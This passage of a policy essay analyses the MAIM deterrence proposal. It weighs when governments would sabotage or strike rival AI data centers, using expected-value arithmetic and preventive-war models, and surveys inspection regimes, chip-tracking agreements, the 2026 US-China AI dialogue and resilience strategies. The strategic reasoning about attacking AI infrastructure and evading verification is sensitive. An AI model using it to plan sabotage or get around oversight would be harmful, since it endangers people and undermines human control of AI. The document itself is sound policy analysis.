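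People who disagree about MAIM also disagree about *L*. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither country gains a comprehensive advantage at any one moment. He also expects many of the gains to take years, because people still have to validate discoveries or manufacture products. If he is right and *L* is only 30, even an attack certain to work would require *p* to be above 67 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, which makes *L* enormous and the threshold very low.

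A series of exercises at RAND suggests that beliefs about *L* affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercises, in which participants advised the US government on how to respond after somebody had developed AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises do not show what a president would do, but the participants reasoned roughly as the rule predicts.

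*C* could be very large between nuclear powers. If *C* is greater than *s* × *L*, the government should not attack even if it is certain that the project is dangerous. With *L* at 100 and an even chance of success, that means any *C* above 50. A small risk of nuclear war might make *C* that high, because a government could regard such a war as worse than losing the AI race. Wildeford and Delaney's claim that American retaliation could deter a Chinese attack implies that *C* is that high. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument requires *C* to be much lower, at least for covert sabotage.

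### Attacking before the site is finished

The rule assumes the government decides only once, but it can usually wait for better information. Suppose again that *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, and that an attack today has a 90 percent chance of success. Attacking now gains the government 90*p* − 20 on average, compared with leaving the site alone. If it waits until it knows whether the project is dangerous, and attacks only if it is, the average gain is 70*p*, as long as the site remains equally vulnerable. That is more than 90*p* − 20 unless *p* is 100 percent.

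But if the owner is burying the site, and an attack on the finished building would succeed only 30 percent of the time, waiting gains only 10*p*, so attacking now is better whenever *p* is above 25 percent. Burial could therefore lead a patient rival to attack a project it would otherwise have left alone.

The best argument for Hendrycks and colleagues' wish to keep data centers exposed to attack is that a rival that can still attack next month has less reason to attack today. This works only if the rival will also learn in time what the computers inside are doing. If there is an even chance that the information arrives too late, waiting gains only 35*p* at a site that stays vulnerable, and attacking now is better when *p* is above about 36 percent.

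The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any project that tried to build a large underground data center. Digging takes years and is easier to see than a change in software, so this red line would be much easier to monitor than a ban on automated research. Enforcing it would require a state to attack a construction site because of what the owner might do there later.

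Israel faced a similar choice in 1981, when Iraq was building a nuclear reactor, Osirak, near Baghdad. Israeli leaders said that bombing the reactor after it started up could spread radioactive material over the city. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June, before Iraq had loaded the fuel. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack gave Iraq a reason to begin a more determined, secret weapons program. When the 1991 war began, American planners had missed most of that program's sites.

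Governments do not always attack a rival that is developing a dangerous weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. American satellites photographed the test site before China's first nuclear test in October 1964, but President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. The United States had bombers that could reach the site but apparently thought the consequences of an attack would be too serious. It also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so one Chinese bomb did not threaten it with domination. A government that expected superintelligence to make its own arsenal useless might have decided differently.

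### False alarms, missed warnings and striking first

In his AI Frontiers critique, Jason Ross Arnold describes two dangers of poor visibility. A government could mistake harmless activity, such as stockpiling chips for a cloud service, for a threat and begin sabotage that leads to retaliation. It could also overlook something important, such as a new model design, and its rival could reach superintelligence unopposed.

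A government cannot reduce both errors just by changing how suspicious it is. Suppose that 30 percent of projects are dangerous, an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time, and *L* and *C* are 100 and 20. A government that cannot tell the projects apart would attack all of them, and 70 percent of its attacks would be mistakes. If 15 percent were dangerous, it would attack none and miss every dangerous project. With perfect information, it would attack only the dangerous projects in both cases. Secrecy therefore doesn't always lead to war, but it makes the government's decision depend on its general fears because it knows little about the particular site.

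Arnold is probably right to worry about how leaders would choose between the two errors, because a missed warning could look fatal. He imagines a spiral in which each government expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. Each knows that the other is thinking the same way, which increases the pressure to act first.

One weakness in the argument for this spiral is that striking first gives less of an advantage against data centers than in a nuclear war. A nuclear first strike helps if it destroys the weapons that the enemy would use to respond. Bombing a rival's data centers would keep it from finishing its project but leave its missiles and hackers intact, so it could still attack the first country's data centers and would have a stronger motive to do so. The pressure that Arnold describes would be much stronger if a project were about to produce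 something that could disable the other side's weapons, since the other side could not respond later.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes how a government in a winner-take-all race may also go first by releasing an unfinished and unsafe AGI system before its rival can release one. Secrecy would encourage this too, because a government that cannot see its rival's progress has to assume that the rival is close behind. MAIM's threats add to the pressure if a developer hopes to finish before it is sabotaged, but they could reduce it if each side were confident that it could stop the other's project at any time.

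Governments may also misjudge their relative strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. The two sides could disagree about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. This is a problem for MAIM because covert sabotage works by keeping the victim unaware, and a government that didn't know its AI systems were failing would overestimate its own power.

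Better information about data centers would not remove uncertainty about what AI can do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps thinks most of the danger comes from the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody is sure what the technology can do. She suggests that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. That might work if everyone could tell when AGI arrived. But if one state developed it in secret, its rivals would remain uncertain, and faster development would leave them less time to find out.

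### When computer security leaves only missiles

A developer that keeps its data center in the open can still prevent most milder forms of sabotage by strengthening its computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways of disabling AI projects by cyberattack so they can avoid using missiles. If good security blocked those attacks, a rival determined to stop the project might have only missiles left.

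Suppose *L* is still 100, a cyberattack costs the attacker 5 and has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project, and a missile strike costs 40 and has a 90 percent chance. Under the decision rule, a government that had to choose one of them would launch a cyberattack when *p* was between 10 and 87.5 percent, and missiles when *p* was higher. If security made cyberattacks useless, the government would launch missiles when *p* was above about 44 percent.

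When a government is between 44 and 87.5 percent confident in its suspicion, better security leads it to launch a missile strike instead of a cyberattack. When it is between 10 and 44 percent confident, better security prevents an attack. Hardening data centers against cyberattack does leave missiles as the only available weapon, but that doesn't necessarily make war more likely. The effect depends on how often governments have a strong but uncertain suspicion and how much they fear the consequences of a missile strike.

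Good security also keeps out spies, so a rival's suspicion is more likely to stay in the middle range, where the rival might choose missiles. This is a better reason for concern than the loss of cyberweapons alone. It also means a developer with excellent security may need another way to show what it is doing.

Countries that are far behind have another reason to dislike good security at their rivals' data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

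### What models of preventive war predict

Political scientists, who studied hidden armament and preventive war long before MAIM, often explain preventive war as the result of a commitment problem. A country that is about to become much stronger cannot make a binding promise not to use its strength later, so a rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) apply this argument to AI and count preventive war among five catastrophic risks of a race. They think preventive war is especially plausible if a country close to AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination.

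Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, ask why preventive wars are not more common. Older models attributed shifts in power to one economy growing faster than another, which a government cannot simply decide to stop. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investment, which is a choice. In their model, a state that can see its rival's investment will attack if the investment threatens a large shift in power. The rival expects this, so it does not invest, and peace holds.

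The result changes if the rival can invest secretly, because it may then hope to present its new weapons as an accomplished fact. The other state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that its rival is arming. Monteiro writes in his summary, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, that preventive war in these cases requires uncertainty about the rival's decision to invest.

This gives Hendrycks and colleagues' view some theoretical support. A rational government would not start a project that rivals can see and stop, whereas secrecy tempts governments to start one and makes rivals fear that they have. But Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to wage it against countries that are not arming. Under the decision rule, too, a perfectly effective attack is worthwhile at 20 percent suspicion, when four out of five attacks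 would be mistakes. Making sabotage easier, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, could therefore make false alarms more dangerous if rivals still cannot tell which projects are harmful.

The peaceful result depends on rivals seeing the decision to arm. A nuclear weapons program consists largely of activities that have few civilian uses, but companies build enormous data centers to earn money, so a rival can observe the whole investment and still not know whether anyone has decided to bid for dominance. The rival needs to know the site's present use and progress, which are the hardest things to see.

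Debs and Monteiro use their model to explain why the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without proof of an active weapons program. Iraq was much weaker than the United States and had no nuclear weapons. A similar attack on the United States or China would do the attacker far more harm, so the invasion is better evidence of how leaders respond to uncertainty than of what they would do to another great power.

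Some other models predict less war. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states do not know in advance how power will shift, so they estimate it from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but less often than in models that assume perfect foresight. If AI progress continues to be gradual, governments could keep revising their estimates in the same way, which would fit Mazarr's expectations. An intelligence recursion would make this harder because past progress would be a poor guide to the next few months.

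*Hedging for Better Bets* considers states that are unsure whether their goals conflict. A declining state can respond to a rising one with limited containment short of war. This gives the rising state less incentive to feign friendship, which makes its friendly signals more credible. In the model, these signals are credible enough to prevent war even when power shifts a great deal, and preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

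American export controls on chips might count as limited containment, and a Chinese decision to open a training site might count as a signal of good intentions. Under the model, opening the site could reassure Washington even while competition continued. But many people in Washington and Beijing already believe the two countries' goals are incompatible. Signals of good intentions are also less likely to calm fears of losing control of AI, since a friendly government could lose control too.

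RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents more pessimistic models. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better by cooperating. In the model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but both choose sabotage. Adding AI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse.

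The result about repeated rounds is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier, since each player can punish the other later. An AI race may be different if one side could win so decisively that later rounds no longer mattered. The models also differ from MAIM, in which the expectation of sabotage is supposed to be enough to deter a country. In the RAND paper's first model, both countries carry out sabotage and are worse off.

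All these results depend on what the modelers assume about gains, losses and information. The models help show why visibility might prevent a war and when it would not, but nobody has good values to put into them for AI.

### The objections of Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote one of the earliest critiques of MAIM, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Wildeford and Delaney credit it for some of their seven points. Mazarr repeats its main objections in his later essay, and Hendrycks and Khoja answer several of them.

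The three argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to trying to stop a rival's entire AI effort, but a weaker one to threatening to delay a single project, which may depend on only a few large sites. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. That would make it slower to build new sites and repair damaged ones, although existing sites could keep running. The threat is also uneven, because the United States has more conventional weapons that can reach mainland China than China has that can reach the continental United States.

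Rehman and his co-authors also say that a state is about as badly off giving up an AI program as having rivals destroy it, since it loses the program either way. If that were true, a state would lose nothing by trying, and only the certainty of failure would deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful against such a state, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. The two losses also differ. A state that gives up an intelligence recursion can still use its data centers for other work, while a state hit by missiles loses buildings and chips worth tens of billions of dollars and may find itself at war. Covert sabotage does the victim much less damage, so the RAND objection is strongest against the mildest attacks.

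A related objection is that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. This assumes that a new AI system could quickly disable all of the rival's means of attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite on a similar question, doubts that even superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear arsenal. Superintelligence might therefore not prevent an attack, but a government that expected it to would still have a reason to hurry and to hide its progress in the final months before reaching it.

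Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They say this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, just as mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 but was later accepted. Nuclear norms changed after the destruction of two cities left no doubt about what the weapon could do, whereas no comparable event has demonstrated that a training run is an act of war.

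The most serious objection is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because nobody would know when a rival's project had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic too. They are right that secrecy is dangerous without MAIM, but a public doctrine of attacking dangerous projects gives the owner of a harmless one a new reason to fear being attacked by mistake, and so to protect the project.

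Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its AI projects and ignores demands for transparency and negotiation, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The strength of this evidence depends on how often peaceful states do the same. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state is bidding for dominance, and that 90 percent of such states would harden their data centers. If only 10 percent of other states would do so, hardening raises the chance that the state is bidding for dominance to 69 percent. If 60 percent of other states would do so, whether to guard against drones and thieves or out of ordinary caution, the chance rises only to 27 percent.

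Iran's attacks have already moved the world toward the second case. MAIM could move it further, because a state that expects sabotage has a reason to protect its data centers even if it has no plan to dominate anyone. Refusing to negotiate would be stronger evidence of such a plan than building protection, since a peaceful state with something to protect would still have an interest in explaining itself. But a state might also refuse because it thinks inspectors would steal its technology or choose targets. Mazarr prefers a policy of hiding and hardening data centers, but even if a completely protected AI industry would be safe from attack, the United States would first spend years building the protection, while rivals saw that their opportunity to attack was disappearing.

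## Proposals that keep sites visible by agreement or drop the need for it

A government that cannot tell what a rival's data centers are doing can try to learn more about them or try to make itself safe without that knowledge. MAIM's supporters and some of its critics want to make data centers more visible through inspections, limits on where chips may be located, or both. Two strategies from RAND focus mainly on making a government safe without that visibility.

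### Inspections obtained by threat

Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They mention technology that would let a government confirm a chip's location, and inspections in which AI systems would examine a data center's work. The MAIM paper also calls for an understanding, modeled on the ABM Treaty, not to fortify data centers, so that sabotage stays possible. The AI inspections would add the most visibility, because rivals can already find most of the large sites but satellites cannot show their current use or progress.

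Inspectors need the owner's consent, and the MAIM paper expects fear of sabotage to make owners give it. MIRI considers this circular, because a government that cannot yet recognize a dangerous project cannot back a demand for inspections with a credible threat. Threatening harmless AI projects or unrelated assets might solve this problem, but MIRI says such threats appear to be unprecedented and warns that anything a state revealed under them would need the closest scrutiny. MIRI also suggests studying inducements, such as a share in AI's benefits, which a government can offer without knowing anything about the other side's data centers.

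Hendrycks and Khoja published their reply five months later. They do not mention the circle, but part of their reply bears on it. They expect deterrence to begin with what each state can do alone, by spying and sabotage, and to "mature into a system of international verification". On this account, a government can start with partial knowledge, learn enough from its spies to make a rough threat, get a little openness in return, and then make a more exact threat. They add that states will not hurry to accept verification without a strong reason, and that a standing threat gives them one.

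This answers MIRI's objection if the spies can see enough at the start. Jason Ross Arnold thinks American laboratories are much easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, so Beijing could start the process more easily than Washington. Starting also gets harder as developers improve their security. Hendrycks and Khoja do not estimate how much a government has to know before others will believe its first threat.

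A government could also begin with a red line whose violation it is certain to see, by threatening to sabotage any known training site whose owner refuses an inspection, whatever the computers inside are doing. If 100 of 1,000 such sites are dangerous, and the owners of 90 percent of the dangerous sites and 30 percent of the harmless ones would refuse, then 90 dangerous sites and 270 harmless ones would stay closed. A closed site would have a 25 percent chance of being dangerous. With the figures from the previous section (a loss of 100 from leaving a dangerous project alone, a loss of 20 from attacking, and a 90 percent chance of success), an attack is worthwhile when that chance is above about 22 percent, so the threat would be just credible.

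If 60 percent of harmless owners refused, the chance would fall to 14 percent, and a rational government would not carry out the threat. The threat is credible only if no more than about a third of harmless owners refuse. The threat also does nothing about hidden sites, because nobody can ask to inspect them.

### Three inspections or seven

Whether innocent owners accept inspections depends on what the inspectors would see. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over inspections in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the places where the ground had shaken. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while the United States was asking for seven.

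Daley points out that no technical expert had worked out either number. Each government had decided how much doubt it could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspections, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years.

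An AI agreement could end the same way. Governments might agree to limit the construction of new campuses but not automated research, because satellites can check only the construction. The agreement would then not cover the activity that MAIM is mainly meant to prevent.

Occasional visits would also catch less in a data center than at a nuclear test site, because a finished training run leaves no residue for inspectors to find. If a forbidden run at a known site lasts three weeks and inspectors arrive on random days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is about 16 percent with three visits a year and about 34 percent with seven. The chance of detecting the run is lower still if the operator switches the chips to other work when the inspectors arrive.

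Inspectors would therefore need continuous records more than visits. Daley considers a deliberately demanding example, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint technical office would receive selected records, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when it found a discrepancy. The agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without capping it.

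His main caution comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why states so rarely agree to control arms. A state has to let its adversary see enough to judge whether it is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses the adversary could exploit in a later crisis or war. An inspector checking how a data center was used might also learn how the site was guarded and powered, or how the developer had improved its algorithms.

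Inspections that expose weaknesses in training sites could do harm outside disputes about AI, even if MAIM's supporters would accept the exposure because they want the sites to be vulnerable. In a war over Taiwan, China or the United States could use what its inspectors had learned. Owners would also worry about theft, since a copied algorithm helps a rival even if nobody attacks the site.

According to Daley, solving one of these problems can worsen another. If a state hands over fewer records to protect its secrets, its rival has more doubt. Better AI tools can find more violations in the same records, but they can also infer more secrets from them, which gives the owner a reason to hand over less. Domestic opponents of an agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

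Daley also limits his argument to cases where neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, warning would help the country that was behind and erase the leader's advantage, so the leader would have no incentive to take part. The MAIM paper assumes that a lead could be decisive, so agreed transparency would be hardest to get in the situation where, according to the paper, states need it most. The paper's answer is that a leader that expects sabotage might prefer inspectors. That may be right, but inspections would then depend once more on the leader already believing the threat.

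Technology might reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, governments could verify compliance with rules on developing and using AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require hardware built only for verification in each data center, plus a shared data center, checked by both sides, where computers could process confidential records without revealing their contents. Inspectors could then learn whether a training run broke the rules without seeing the code.

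A shared data center of this kind would also be a natural place to run the AI inspectors in the MAIM paper, because neither side would trust software that ran only on the other's machines. But someone has to install the hardware in every site that matters, and the hardware would not reveal a site that its owner had not declared.

### Keeping data centers concentrated on purpose

Chips could also become harder to watch if developers no longer needed to keep them together. The sympathetic commenter below Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests states that value mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their computing anyway. They would disclose how much they had, where it was and what it was used for, and would forgo various ways of hardening it. The commenter thinks a state could impose some of these conditions by threat but would need its rival's agreement for others.

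Such an agreement would change little today, since developers already prefer large campuses. It would begin to constrain them when they wanted to disperse, and by then a state that feared sabotage would have the most to gain by breaking it. Enforcing it would also require counting the chips outside the agreed sites. The five largest known sites have only about a quarter of the total power of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, so a state would have to close or merge many data centers before its rival could watch just a handful.

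Wildeford and Delaney mention a related measure, in which states agree to make AI infrastructure more specialized. If the chips used to answer customers' questions could not train a large model, a rival could infer a site's use from its equipment. This would help a rival detect training runs, but it would help much less with detecting an intelligence recursion, because the chips that run a chatbot could also run automated researchers.

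A data center left unprotected to reassure a rival is also exposed to other attackers. Few countries can reach the American mainland with missiles, but Iran has already hit data centers in the Gulf, and the Emirates are unlikely to leave theirs unprotected so that China and the United States can trust each other.

*Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the United States and China, describes two ways to make a site vulnerable mainly to one rival. Each government could hold a switch that disables the computers the other has installed since the deal. Alternatively, the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's data centers without killing people or attacking its homeland.

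This would make the threat much easier to believe, because the attacker would lose so little by carrying it out. It would also lower the standard of proof. In the example above, if the cost of an attack fell from 20 to 5, attacking would be worthwhile above a 6 percent suspicion instead of 22 percent. A government with a switch would use it by mistake more often, although each mistake would destroy equipment rather than start a war. Hackers would also have a strong reason to try to operate the switch.

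### Red lines drawn at the chips

MIRI's own answer to this circular problem is to move the red line to an earlier stage that rivals can watch. Its April 2025 essay suggests drawing the line at the making of advanced chips, or at their concentration in the data centers that frontier training requires. States would use deterrence to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of trying to interrupt it near the end. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

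A government could monitor such a red line by tracking data centers' location and capacity, which are the easiest things to learn about them. But companies crossed this line years ago and use those data centers for ordinary business, so a rival would have to give up something it already has. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of threat compellence and thought it usually harder than deterrence, partly because the other side has to give way in public. Few governments would give way to a rival that was keeping its own chips, which is a reason to seek an agreement that binds both.

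*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (November 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could continue safely. The agreement would limit the total number of operations used in training. The table compares its thresholds with the training compute of models mentioned in earlier sections and of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

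| Operations in a new training run | Rule | Past runs of this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Orion-100B (7×10²⁰) |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-1 (6×10²²), Covenant-72B (5×10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1 (4×10²⁴), gpt-oss-120B (5×10²⁴), Grok 4 (5×10²⁶) |

To enforce the thresholds, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Colossus 2 has almost 70,000 times that much computing power.

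The two limits fit together reasonably well. At the speeds assumed earlier for hidden sites, 16 H100s would need a year and a half to six years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a legal, unmonitored cluster could not easily complete a prohibited run by itself. But its owner could pass the lower threshold of 10²² operations in one to three weeks, and several owners could link their clusters over the internet, as Covenant-72B's developers did.

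Satellites could not enforce the limit on clusters, which is 16 H100 equivalents, because 16 H100s use only about as much electricity as 16 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding a site from outside becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100 equivalents, more than 600 times the limit. Scher and colleagues rely instead on supply records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers, inspections on demand, and the intelligence agencies and police of the member countries. Each government would search its own territory partly for its rival's benefit, which no government would do under MAIM.

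The draft's main advantage is that it prohibits training runs far smaller than the dangerous ones. MIRI complained that under MAIM, very little separates permitted AI work from a decisive advantage. Under the draft, a few hundred hidden chips could break the strict threshold within months, but a run the size of Grok 4's would need 500 times as many operations, and more than 100,000 chips to finish in a similar time. Inspectors could miss many small violations and still have a good chance of noticing a large one.

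Better algorithms would shrink that distance, because developers could get a more capable model from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes verification harder, and to enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. Their proposal faces much the same difficulty as MAIM, because the banned research would not need a dedicated building and inspectors would have to find out what researchers were working on. Researchers who wanted to talk could at least do so safely if both governments kept their promises.

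Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today, although advances in AI could weaken it. They say governments do not yet have the political will, and they acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through inspections. The coalition would pressure violators with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, disrupt their projects. Sabotage therefore remains in reserve, as in Yudkowsky's 2023 article, but a breach of an agreed rule would justify it.

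*Plan A* requires less sacrifice. It also relies on joint control of chips, but companies would keep training in the audited data centers, under a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raised together. The AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. China might welcome an enforced tie because it is behind, but the United States would have to give up more because it is ahead.

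Agreements also end, which Astral Codex Ten treats as the largest risk if the plan proceeds too slowly. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years in practice. If an AI agreement collapsed after both countries had registered their chips, each would have a list of the other's sites, compiled with the other's help. Coe and Vaynman's warning about access applies here too, because a government could use the list that once reassured it to choose targets.

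### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not come close to adopting any of these proposals. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

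In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to use their new AI dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents.

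Neither Xinhua's announcement nor the remarks Sputnik quotes mention data centers, inspections or limits on computing. On November 16, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, the incident channel was still not operating, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials had mostly relied on direct contact between senior figures.

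A working channel could still prevent some mistakes. A government that saw something alarming at a foreign data center could ask about it, and one that had lost control of an AI system could say so before its rival drew the wrong conclusion. But each side would reveal only what it chose to, and a state with a secret project would not report it. The channel resembles Daley's exchange of warnings but also covers accidents. Unlike the channel, his proposal would have states declare large training runs.

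The Institute for Progress (IFP) has recommended that Washington use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Preparing these measures would not commit either side to anything, which may make it easier to agree on. It would also shorten the delay if leaders later wanted inspections quickly.

Washington has worked on chips with its partners instead of with Beijing. In November the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, VOA reports. They promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The declaration also treats the energy systems and computer networks behind AI as critical infrastructure. The signatories' wish to protect these systems is hard to reconcile with the MAIM proposal's advice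 to leave data centers exposed. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said Beijing opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Tracking chips through such cooperation may give Washington a better count of what reaches China, but it does not give China a count of American chips, as joint control would.

### Living with less visibility

Without an agreement, a government can still try to reduce the harm it would suffer if a rival succeeded. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States do this. Mueller also co-wrote RAND's early critique of MAIM. Riding out a nuclear attack means absorbing it and responding afterwards. A country that can do this does not have to fire its missiles at the first ambiguous warning.

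Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes.

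The previous section's decision rule shows how resilience could make up for poor visibility. If a dangerous project would cause a loss of 100, an attack that costs 20 and has a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile once the government is more than 22 percent sure that a site is dangerous. If better defenses cut the loss to 40, the government would have to be more than 56 percent sure. It could then leave many more ambiguous sites alone, because failing to attack a dangerous one would do less damage.

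The strategy depends on whether such defenses are possible. Nobody can test a defense against weapons that a future AI system has not yet designed, and if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about superintelligence, the loss might be close to total despite the defender's preparations. One country's resilience also does little to reassure the other. If the United States became much harder to hurt, China might fear an American breakthrough more.

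Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, tries to reassure the other side as well. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would adopt the promise as doctrine. The two countries would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also seek the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. The centerpiece would be resilience across society, from cybersecurity to disaster recovery, combined with a guaranteed ability to retaliate against any attacker.

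Mazarr concedes that promises alone would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He relies more on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He wrote that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts, according to most reports, saw a gradual competition in which the wide use of AI mattered as much as the best model. He admits that this could change if a single, profound threshold appeared. An intelligence recursion would be such a threshold, and a government could cross it at a site its rival had been watching for years.

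He wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own AI infrastructure. If China followed the same advice, American intelligence on Chinese AI would get worse. A promise not to attack is also less reassuring when it comes from a country that is moving its chips out of sight.

Much of the protection Mazarr wants does not require secrecy, though. Spare capacity, air defenses and saved copies of a model's weights make an attack less useful even if the attacker knows where every site is. In the earlier example, at least one of the ten independent sites would probably still survive. Governments could build this resilience while exchanging test results and incident warnings, as Bessent has described. MAIM's proponents would still object, since they want sabotage to work, but a rival would have fewer grounds to suspect a hidden project.

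Wildeford and Delaney's strategy of hardening, concealment and a prior commitment to massive retaliation depends on the rival's ignorance. They point out that this strategy would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory, which MAIM would give up. They write that accepting MAIM would lock in the present balance of power and forgo a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. American politicians might also call negotiation under a Chinese threat weakness or submission to blackmail.

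The same features would give Beijing reason for alarm. A rival that wanted to keep the option of dominance, hid its progress and refused limits would look much like the state that the MAIM proposal warns about. In Debs and Monteiro's model, secret investment leads a state to attack without proof, and here such investment would be a matter of policy. Deterring an attack would then depend on whether Chinese leaders believed the threat of retaliation. They might believe that Washington would retaliate for a missile strike, but they would have more reason to doubt that it would do so for covert sabotage it could not trace or could not distinguish from a software fault.

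Wildeford and Delaney do not endorse this option, but the United States could begin it without China's consent, which inspections and joint control of chips require. China could also begin a similar policy alone, and American analysts would then have to judge Chinese projects with even less information than they have now.
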